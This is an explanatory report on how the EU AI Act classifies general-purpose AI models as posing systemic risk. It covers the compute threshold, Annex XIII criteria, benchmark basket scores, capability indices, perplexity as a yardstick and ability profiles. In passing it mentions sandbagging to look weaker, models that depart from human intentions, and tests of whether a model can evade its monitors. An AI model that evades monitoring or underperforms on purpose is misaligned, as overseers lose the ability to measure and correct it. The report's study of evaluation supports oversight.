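# Testing general-purpose AI models across tasks and domains to identify systemic risk

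## Why test results matter in European AI law

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems built for particular uses, but one chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. That chapter requires every provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the market, to supply certain documents and disclosures. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have considerably more obligations, because a failure or misuse of the most capable models could do harm across the Union.

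The European Commission, the EU's executive, and its AI Office determine whether a model belongs in the stricter tier. The Commission can consider how much computation went into training the model, how many people use it, and how it performs on tests. A provider can report the first two as quantities, but the third depends on which tests the Commission picks, how it runs them, and what score it treats as high enough. The Act leaves almost all of those choices open.

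Test results have mattered a good deal since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A few days earlier, the evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

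The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change its rules on classification. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrites one definition in Article 3 ("safety component") and adds two about company size. Articles 51 and 55 and Annex XIII, which most of the discussion below relies on, remain as adopted in 2024.

### Three definitions

Points 63 to 65 of Article 3 define the key terms, each building on the one before. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A superb chess program does not qualify because it does only one thing, nor does a model that attempts everything but does it badly. The definition applies whether the model is released as a free download, a paid online service or in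 some other way. The model must also be one that other developers can build into their own products. Models still in research or prototyping, before any release, are excluded. The definition mentions training by "self-supervision", in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, only as an example.

Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in ..." general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a stronger model comes out, so a model that met it last year may not meet it now. The word "recorded" makes some kind of testing part of the definition, even where another indicator is used in practice, because a model can't be compared with recorded capabilities unless someone has measured them. The definition refers to the most advanced models in the plural, but doesn't say how many to include or what to do when one leads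 in mathematics and another in biology.

Point 65 sets three conditions for systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach (how many people and businesses use it) or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain. That chain runs from the model's developer through application makers to their customers, so one flaw in a model can turn up in thousands of products.

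The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives examples of systemic risk that include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. The last example fits poorly with the first part of the definition, which ties systemic risk to capability, because a mediocre model in very wide use can also discriminate. The Commission reads the definition more broadly, accepting in the same document that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their "scaffolding", the software around a model that supplies it with tools and memory.

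### What a test consists of

The Act defines "floating-point operation" but not "benchmark", "task" or "generality". It defines the performance of an AI *system* as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, but that definition is of little use for a model without a particular purpose. The terms used in practice come from AI research instead.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Each item is a single task, such as answering a multiple-choice chemistry question or repairing faulty software, where hidden checks pass only if the model has fixed the fault. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right.

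Suppose a model answers 150 of a benchmark's 200 items correctly, scoring 75%. If the items are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of that score is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200, or about 3 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%, so a rival that scores 72% may be just as good. This uncertainty is a problem for a law that depends on whether one model "matches" another. Longer benchmarks only partly solve it, because halving the margin takes four times as many items.

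Elicitation is everything the tester does to bring out what the model can do. It includes the wording of the instructions, tools such as a web browser or code interpreter, the number of attempts, and the time the model has to work before answering. These choices can change scores a lot. If a regulator gives a model one attempt and no tools, then compares its score with one that another developer obtained using ten attempts and a code interpreter, the comparison mostly reflects the difference in test procedures.

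Unlike a test score, training compute can be determined without testing the model. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes computation for every activity meant to improve the model before deployment. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists pre-training (the long first phase, on huge amounts of data), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. The total excludes computation the model later uses to answer questions, although this can also raise its test score.

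### Two routes into the tier

Article 51(1) provides two ways to classify a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. Under point (a), as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), the Commission can designate a model by individual decision, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. To do so, it must find that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those in point (a), considering the criteria in Annex XIII. The words "or an impact" allow the Commission to designate a widely used model that is not at the frontier.

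Article 51(2) adds a shortcut to the first route by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days. The presumption is rebuttable. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that, under Article 52, a provider may argue that its model's particular characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks.

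The presumption also applies only to models above the compute threshold, and the article does not presume that models below it fail to qualify. On this wording, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would meet point (a) without the presumption if it matched the best models on suitable benchmarks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the first route more narrowly, calling it the "compute threshold condition", although the text after that label is about capabilities. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so the broader reading remains available.

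Neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII names a benchmark. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, although only paragraph 2 contains a number. A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission changes or adds to non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 97, which the Digital Omnibus restated without removing the Commission's power to adopt these acts, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more.

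Progress has been slow. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on reporting by the news service MLex. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. On testing, the European Commission has announced that the AI Office will clarify how it classifies models, drawing on a research project at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science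 service.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

For a designation under point (b), the Commission must take seven criteria into account. In the text reproduced as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, they are, in shortened form:

- (a) the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model acquires in training;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens (short pieces of text);
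- (c) training compute, in FLOP or through stand-ins such as the cost, time or energy of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities;
- (f) high impact on the internal market through reach, which the law presumes once 10,000 or more registered businesses in the EU have access to the model;
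- (g) how many end-users have registered.

The first three points describe what went into the model, and the last two describe who uses it. Only point (e) is directly about what the model can do. It mentions four things a test should look at and is more specific about this than the rest of the Act.

One measure is the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, which indicates its breadth before anyone fine-tunes it for a particular job. The count depends on where one task stops and the next begins, since translation into forty languages could be one task or forty.

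Another is "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks", which ordinary benchmarks measure poorly because a score on a fixed set of questions reflects what a model can already do. To measure learning, a tester has to set a task the model has not seen, give it some examples or a chance to practise, and see how far and how fast its results improve. Two models with the same average score could differ widely in their ability to learn.

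The next pair is autonomy and scalability. Autonomy is roughly how much a model can do without a person stepping in. The Act does not define scalability, which could mean running many copies at once or performance that keeps rising as the model gets more computing power. The test would depend on which meaning the tester chose.

The last is the set of tools the model can access. Elicitation is a legal matter as well as a technical one, because a test without tools leaves out something the annex expressly requires the Commission to consider. In its guidance on AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), the Commission writes that the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

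Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk associated with it. Recitals are not binding in the way articles are, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The standard is demanding, because a broad set of exam questions might predict capability quite well and still be a weak predictor of whether the model would help somebody attack a power grid. The recital also says that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, when other businesses start to work with it, and it describes training compute as just "one of the relevant approximations". The lawmakers therefore had doubts about both test results and training compute, and asked for them to be used together.

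### Testing to classify, and testing afterwards

The Act uses testing for two separate purposes. Under Article 51, test results help determine whether a model matches the most advanced ones and so enters the stricter tier. Once a model is in that tier, Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires the provider to evaluate it under "standardised protocols and tools". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These evaluations are meant to find particular dangers and reduce them. They need not compare the model with others, and there is no pass mark that takes a model back out of the tier.

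If a developer shows that its model refuses nearly every request for help with a weapon, that result is useful evidence about a safeguard and belongs under Article 55. It does little to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because a model can refuse to do something it is able to do. It is also a mistake to treat a high general score as showing that the model is dangerous in some specific way.

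Once a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the provider must also assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model against theft and misuse. These duties come on top of the ordinary ones, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists as technical documentation, information for downstream developers, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are normally exempt from the first two, but under Article 53(2) they lose that exemption when classified, so classification adds the most duties for them. The classified model also goes on a public list.

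There is no official standard yet for the "standardised protocols" in Article 55. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing on the law's timetable. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Following the code helps a provider show compliance, but it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised European standard would. A provider that follows neither the code nor such a standard must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance under *Article 55*.

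This arrangement is circular, because the Act requires the most searching tests only of models that are already in the tier. Test results would matter most in classifying models below 10^25 FLOP, but Article 55 does not require the providers of those models to produce any. The Commission can run evaluations itself, and Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows that it may appoint independent experts and request access to the model. But Article 92 is meant for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so it is at best an indirect way to gather evidence for classification. For a model below the threshold, the Commission may have to rely largely on scores that developers and outside testers chose to publish and obtained with their own elicitation methods.

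## The case for one score from a basket of benchmarks

Developers already publish their models' results on a handful of well-known benchmarks. A regulator could therefore classify models cheaply by combining those results into one number, a basket score, and comparing it with the score of an agreed reference model. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe such a method in detail in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote the paper as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

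The study offers a way to tell whether a model has high-impact capabilities in the sense of Article 3(64). It explicitly excludes from its scope the question of whether the method is suitable for legal classification under Article 51. It also leaves the choice of reference model to the regulator, because that choice depends on law, policy and attitudes to risk as well as statistics.

### Why one number might be enough

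Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and the proposal relies on this tendency. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique, measures how strong the tendency is and uses it to give each model a single score.

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Scores might run from 60% to 95% on an easy benchmark and from 5% to 30% on a hard one, so the analyst first puts the columns on a common scale. To do this, the analyst subtracts the column's average from each score and divides the result by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model on any benchmark.

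PCA then gives each benchmark a weight. Multiplying each of a model's standardised scores by the weight for that benchmark and adding up the results gives one number per model. PCA chooses the weights that spread these numbers out as much as possible, with the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always increase the spread. The resulting number is the model's value on the first principal component, or PC1. Each later component is the weighted sum that spreads the models out most while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as benchmarks.

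With two benchmarks, each model is a dot on a graph, with its score on one test along the bottom and its score on the other up the side. If the dots lie close to a rising line, a model's position along that line, which is PC1, captures almost all the information in both scores. If the dots form a round cloud, no direction is better than any other, and a single number loses half the information.

The share of variance that PC1 accounts for shows how strongly the four benchmarks are correlated. It would be about 25% if they were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

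When PC1 accounts for a large share of the variance and its weights are all positive and similar, a model can get a high value only by doing well on most of the tests, so researchers read it as "general capability". This is still an interpretation, because PCA can show that scores rise together but not why. Larger models with more training data tend to improve at most things, so a dominant first component would appear even if skill in chemistry and skill in programming had nothing in common except that both improve with a bigger budget. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully shown what the components mean, and that the results depend on which models and benchmarks go into the table.

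The idea comes from 2024 work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto on "observational scaling laws". A scaling law is an empirical relation between the resources used to train a model and its performance. Researchers usually find one by training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used the benchmark results of existing models. According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, Ruan's team found that three components explained 97% of the variance in those results, and that the resulting capability measure rose in a regular way with the logarithm of training compute.

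Hobbhahn and colleagues add that rankings of machine-learning systems generally carry over from one benchmark to another, so the choice of tests shouldn't matter much. The study they cite compared image classifiers, so it only weakly supports a claim about language models that write software and use tools.

### Choosing the benchmarks

The proposal sets out five conditions for including a benchmark:

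- It should be generally accepted, for instance because more than 100 papers cite it or because developers use it to compare their best models.
- It should measure general capabilities, or add a skill that the rest of the basket lacks.
- It must not be saturated. A benchmark counts as saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling.
- It should be public, at least if providers are to run it themselves. The regulator may still keep hidden test items to catch cheating.
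- It should be affordable. Warning signs are a cost above $1,000 per model, or more than three days' work for one skilled person.

The definition of saturation is very lenient. In the paper's data, the three strongest models scored 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9% on the programming test HumanEval. The test is not saturated under the one-point rule, yet the authors think it plausible that it no longer separates the best models. Mislabelled answers can also keep every model below 99%, so the authors would let the regulator lower the ceiling, which makes saturation partly a matter of judgement.

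They suggest six benchmarks that were in wide use in 2025. A later section considers which of them still separate the leading models.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Proposed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions from many academic subjects, with ten options each | One run |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes | Average of three runs |
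| MATH-level-5 | Solve problems from the hardest of five levels of a mathematics test | Average of three runs |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | Average of three runs |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 50 of the 500 tasks, with tools |
| MLE-bench | Carry out machine-learning engineering projects | The "lite" selection, with tools |

On the first four benchmarks, the model reasons in writing before it answers and sees no worked examples. The last two are agent benchmarks, for which the proposal would give the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. It doesn't call for the best possible set-up, on the grounds that the regulator only needs to know how models compare. That reasoning is sound if a modest set-up lowers every model's score by about the same amount, which is far from certain.

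### The formula

Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrated the method on 33 models, using only the first four benchmarks. Once the analyst has worked out the averages, standard deviations and weights, the whole calculation reduces to one line. Let P, G, M and H stand for a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. Then:

PC1 = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

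Subtracting 5.25 sets the average score of the 33 models to zero. A model that got everything wrong would score −5.25, and one that got everything right would score 4.90.

As an example, the authors arbitrarily chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. It scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests, which gives:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

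The report gives 0.99 because its authors used unrounded weights. In this example, any model that scored at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that score. This was a low bar even when the report came out. According to the report, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025.

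On the standardised scale, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights of 0.264, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.233. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight per percentage point in the formula because the models' scores on it were closer together than their scores on the other three tests, so a one-point difference is larger relative to the spread.

With weights this even, PCA adds little to a plain average. Averaging the four percentages puts the top 20 models in the same order as PC1 does. The paper acknowledges this and proposes a simplified version, in which the regulator scales every benchmark from 0 to 1 and either weights them equally or sets the weights with expert advice. According to the paper, this would lose very little accuracy and be easier to explain. For a legal decision that a provider might challenge in court, the plain average looks like the better choice, because its weights don't change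 when somebody adds models to the table.

Both versions let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same PC1 values, 1.83 and 1.78, but DeepSeek-V3 scored nearly ten percentage points higher in mathematics, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the other three tests. A regulator who saw only the basket score would miss this difference.

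### A screen to save effort

Running all six benchmarks on every model would waste money, since most models are nowhere near the frontier. The proposal therefore has three steps, with cut-offs that the authors describe as illustrative:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
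3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks, including the expensive agent tasks, and calculates the basket score.

The second step is unclear about whether a model drops out for missing one of the two cut-offs or only for missing both. If missing one is enough, the screen works well on the paper's table, removing 22 of the 33 models after at most three cheap tests and keeping all nine that match or exceed GPT-4o.

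The order of the steps matters, however, because a model reaches the agent benchmarks only after passing three tests of written questions. If a developer built a model that was excellent at operating software but mediocre at academic questions, the screen would clear it before anyone had tested its ability to operate software. This would be a serious omission, because Annex XIII lists autonomy and access to tools among the things the Commission must consider.

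### The evidence from 33 models

In the example, the first three components account for 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance. The 69% is well above the 25% that unrelated tests would produce, and corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of benchmarks. That is a substantial link, but the basket score still doesn't capture nearly a third of the variation. The three components together account for 93%, but this means less than the 97% that Ruan and colleagues found, because with only four benchmarks the three largest components always account for at least 75%.

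Hobbhahn and colleagues then tested whether the ranking would hold if the data changed. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings, 0 if half the pairs have switched, and −1 if all have. Thirty-three models make 528 pairs, so each tau corresponds to a number of switched pairs.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switched, of 528 |
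|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points | 0.966 | 9 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.818 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

For noise of 10 points, the paper gives two values of tau, 0.7208 and 0.8182. Only 0.8182 corresponds to a whole number of pairs, so the other is probably left over from an earlier draft. The paper also reports tests that removed models at random, each repeated 100 times. Tau averaged 0.993 with ten models removed, 0.978 with twenty and 0.813 with thirty.

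The paper concludes that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but its annex calls the analysis preliminary, which is easier to defend. The paper describes the noise levels as big, but the smallest is no more than ordinary sampling error, which can be about 3 points for a 200-item benchmark. Kendall's tau also counts every pair of models equally, and most pairs are easy to rank, such as o1-preview and Llama-2. A regulator needs the order to be reliable near the cut-off, where Mistral Large fell short of GPT-4o's score by 0.05, the equivalent of about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

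Removing benchmarks shows that the four agree with one another fairly well, but not that they cover what matters. All four consist of short, self-contained problems with checkable answers. The example included neither of the proposed agent benchmarks, so the 69% could fall once they were added.

### Faults in the data

The paper describes its table as a mock example with "many known failures". The most striking is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that was among the strongest available in early 2025. It came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. The screen would have cleared it at the first step because it scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, came fifth.

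Other rows look just as doubtful. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would give about 10%. QwQ-32B-Preview has 2.7% on MMLU-Pro and 80.5% on HumanEval, and Llama-2-13B has zero on three of the four tests. A small number of missing scores were filled in using PCA but not marked, so a reader can't tell whether the strange entries are bad estimates or failed test runs.

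These faults also affect the other models' scores, because PCA calculates its averages and weights from the whole table. Three models whose tests broke or appear to have broken (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Llama-2-13B) together supply about 38% of the variance along PC1, which the paper interprets as differences in general capability.

These problems don't refute the idea of a basket score, and a properly funded regulator could rerun the tests and check every entry. But the DeepSeek-R1 case shows how the method is likely to go wrong in practice. A strong model looks weak if the test is set up carelessly or if its provider sandbags to stay out of the stricter tier. A regulator can't distinguish either case from a model that really is weak by using the formula alone.

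### Combined indices in current use

The 2025 proposal needs a score for every model on every test. Such a complete table is hard to maintain because developers publish different sets of scores and researchers keep replacing old benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by using a different statistical method.

It uses item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. According to the explanatory notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that an analyst can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the tests. In its basic form, the expected score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

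expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

This method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. If B then scores 50% on a harder benchmark, that benchmark is two units more difficult than the easy one. If model C scores 73% on the harder benchmark, it is one unit above B and therefore three above A. Epoch AI's calculation does this for many models and benchmarks at once and finds the values that best fit all the results.

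This is useful to the Commission, which may have only a few published scores for a model below the compute threshold. It also lets the Commission retire a saturated benchmark without starting a new scale, if enough models have been tested on both the old benchmark and its replacement. The method still assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, so, like PCA, it has difficulty with a model that is excellent at biology and poor at everything else.

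The index also has published margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI has estimated frontier progress at 16.6 points a year, so the interval spans about five months of progress. Even an index that pools many tests may not reliably distinguish two models released a few months apart.

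The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, is in effect the simplified version of the 2025 proposal with one organisation in charge. The company runs a fixed set of evaluations on each model itself and takes a weighted average of the results. Because it tests every model under the same conditions, differences in elicitation are less of a problem than they are with scores that developers report. The drawbacks are that Artificial Analysis decides what the index measures through its choice of tests and weights, and that scores from different versions of the index can't be compared directly.

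### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that needs no benchmark questions. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, the natural measure is how well the model predicts that text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the loss, and raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. A lower perplexity means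 better predictions. Developers normally measure this after pre-training, before the later stages that turn the model into an assistant.

Pachocki wants to use perplexity for a different purpose from classification under the AI Act. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A measure that could support a shared limit might also support a legal cut-off, so the arguments for and against it apply to the Act as well.

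The main argument for perplexity is that, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It has no answer key that could leak and doesn't need experts to choose questions, though someone still has to choose the text.

Perplexity is less closely linked to what a model can do than one might expect. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity will not always select the more accurate one. In a made-up example, two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55% every time, so it gets all ten right, with a perplexity of 1.82. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth. It gets the tenth wrong, but its perplexity is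 only 1.11 because it was so confident about the other nine.

Comparing models from different developers is a more immediate problem. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that perplexity depends on the test data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The Act's definition requires a comparison with the most advanced models, whoever made them, and at present perplexity can't provide one. Mowshowitz still thinks it is useful for tracking successive models from the same developer.

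### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Models with nearly equal losses can differ in capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a better (lower) loss of about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses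 but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

The capability scores in this argument come from an index that Anthropic calculates internally, so outsiders can't fully check them, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. But independent evidence points the same way. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* analysed 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each underlying base model's perplexity on the same recent texts, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and compared it with the finished model's score on the Epoch index. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the best open models' overall improvement of 13.3 points a year. The margin of error is wide (35% to 75%), and Ivanov is unsure whether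 the result applies to the leading closed models. Even so, it suggests that a test of pre-training alone would miss about half of recent progress.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, sets out two further objections from Kaplan. First, a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text however capable it was. Second, Kaplan fears that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models that depart from human intentions. He mentions evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

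Kaplan would have laboratories track three things alongside loss, instead of relying on a single limit on it. The first is a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index, which is close to what Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the Commission. The others are tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories and verify the figures, because nobody outside can test some of the most capable models.

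## The case for a profile of separate abilities

A basket score can hide differences in what models are good at, as it did with DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An ability profile shows these differences by giving each model a separate score for each cognitive ability. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to produce one.

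The report by Burden and colleagues belongs to the same Joint Research Centre collection as the basket-score proposal, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position either. However, they address a different legal question, whether a model is general-purpose at all under Article 3(63), and leave systemic risk to other reports in the collection. Using their profile to identify systemic risk therefore extends the framework, and some parts would have to work differently.

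### The trouble with averaging percentages

Burden and colleagues reject average benchmark accuracy as a measure of competence. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so 50% on one may be a better result than 70% on another. They also differ in how much a model can raise its score by guessing. A model that knows the answers to 40% of the items on a multiple-choice test and guesses the rest will score about 55% if the items have four options and 46% if they have ten.

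Comparing models with the human average alone doesn't fix this. Suppose people average 50% on two benchmarks and a model scores 37.5% on both. If everybody scores close to 50% on the first benchmark, the model is worse than almost everyone. If people's scores on the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the model beats more than a third of them.

The framework instead relies on Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). The framework's four authors all worked on ADeLe, so they are recommending their own method. ADeLe's central distinction is between performance, which depends on the mix of items in a test, and ability, which shouldn't. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of about 3,800 science items right. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times, the model's accuracy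 would fall below 40%, even though the model hadn't changed. Its ability score would stay at 4.3, because ADeLe measures the success rate at each level of difficulty separately.

ADeLe also needs results from only the model being scored, unlike principal component analysis and item response theory. A failed test run therefore spoils only that model's score, and a competitor's new release can't change it.

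### From human intelligence to four domains

The choice of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely accepted account of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it largely from correlations between people's results on different tests. It has a general intelligence factor at the top, ten broad abilities below that (such as reading and writing, or short-term memory), and more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom.

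In 2021, Tolan and colleagues used a list of 14 abilities to study AI in the workplace. The list draws on this theory and on research into animals and AI, and ranges from memory and planning to navigation and emotional self-control. Burden and colleagues kept four of the 14, which they consider the minimum for a general-purpose model, while accepting that another selection may be defensible:

- Attention and search is the ability to focus on the relevant parts of a stream of information and find items that meet given criteria.
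- Comprehension and compositional expression is the ability to understand language or other representations of meaning, and to produce and express ideas.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction is the ability to generalise from examples, learn from instructions or demonstrations, and build up knowledge at different levels of abstraction.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning is the ability to represent quantities and logical relations and infer new information from them, including probabilities and counterfactuals.

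A model gets six scores in total, because comprehension is scored separately from expression, and logical reasoning separately from reasoning with numbers.

These are human categories and may not fit machines. Zhou and colleagues concede that "working memory" and "processing speed", both standard in human testing, are not very insightful for AI. Psychologists group narrow skills into a broad ability because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, and language models may not follow the same pattern. One statistical analysis of language models found three underlying factors, but another, months later, found one.

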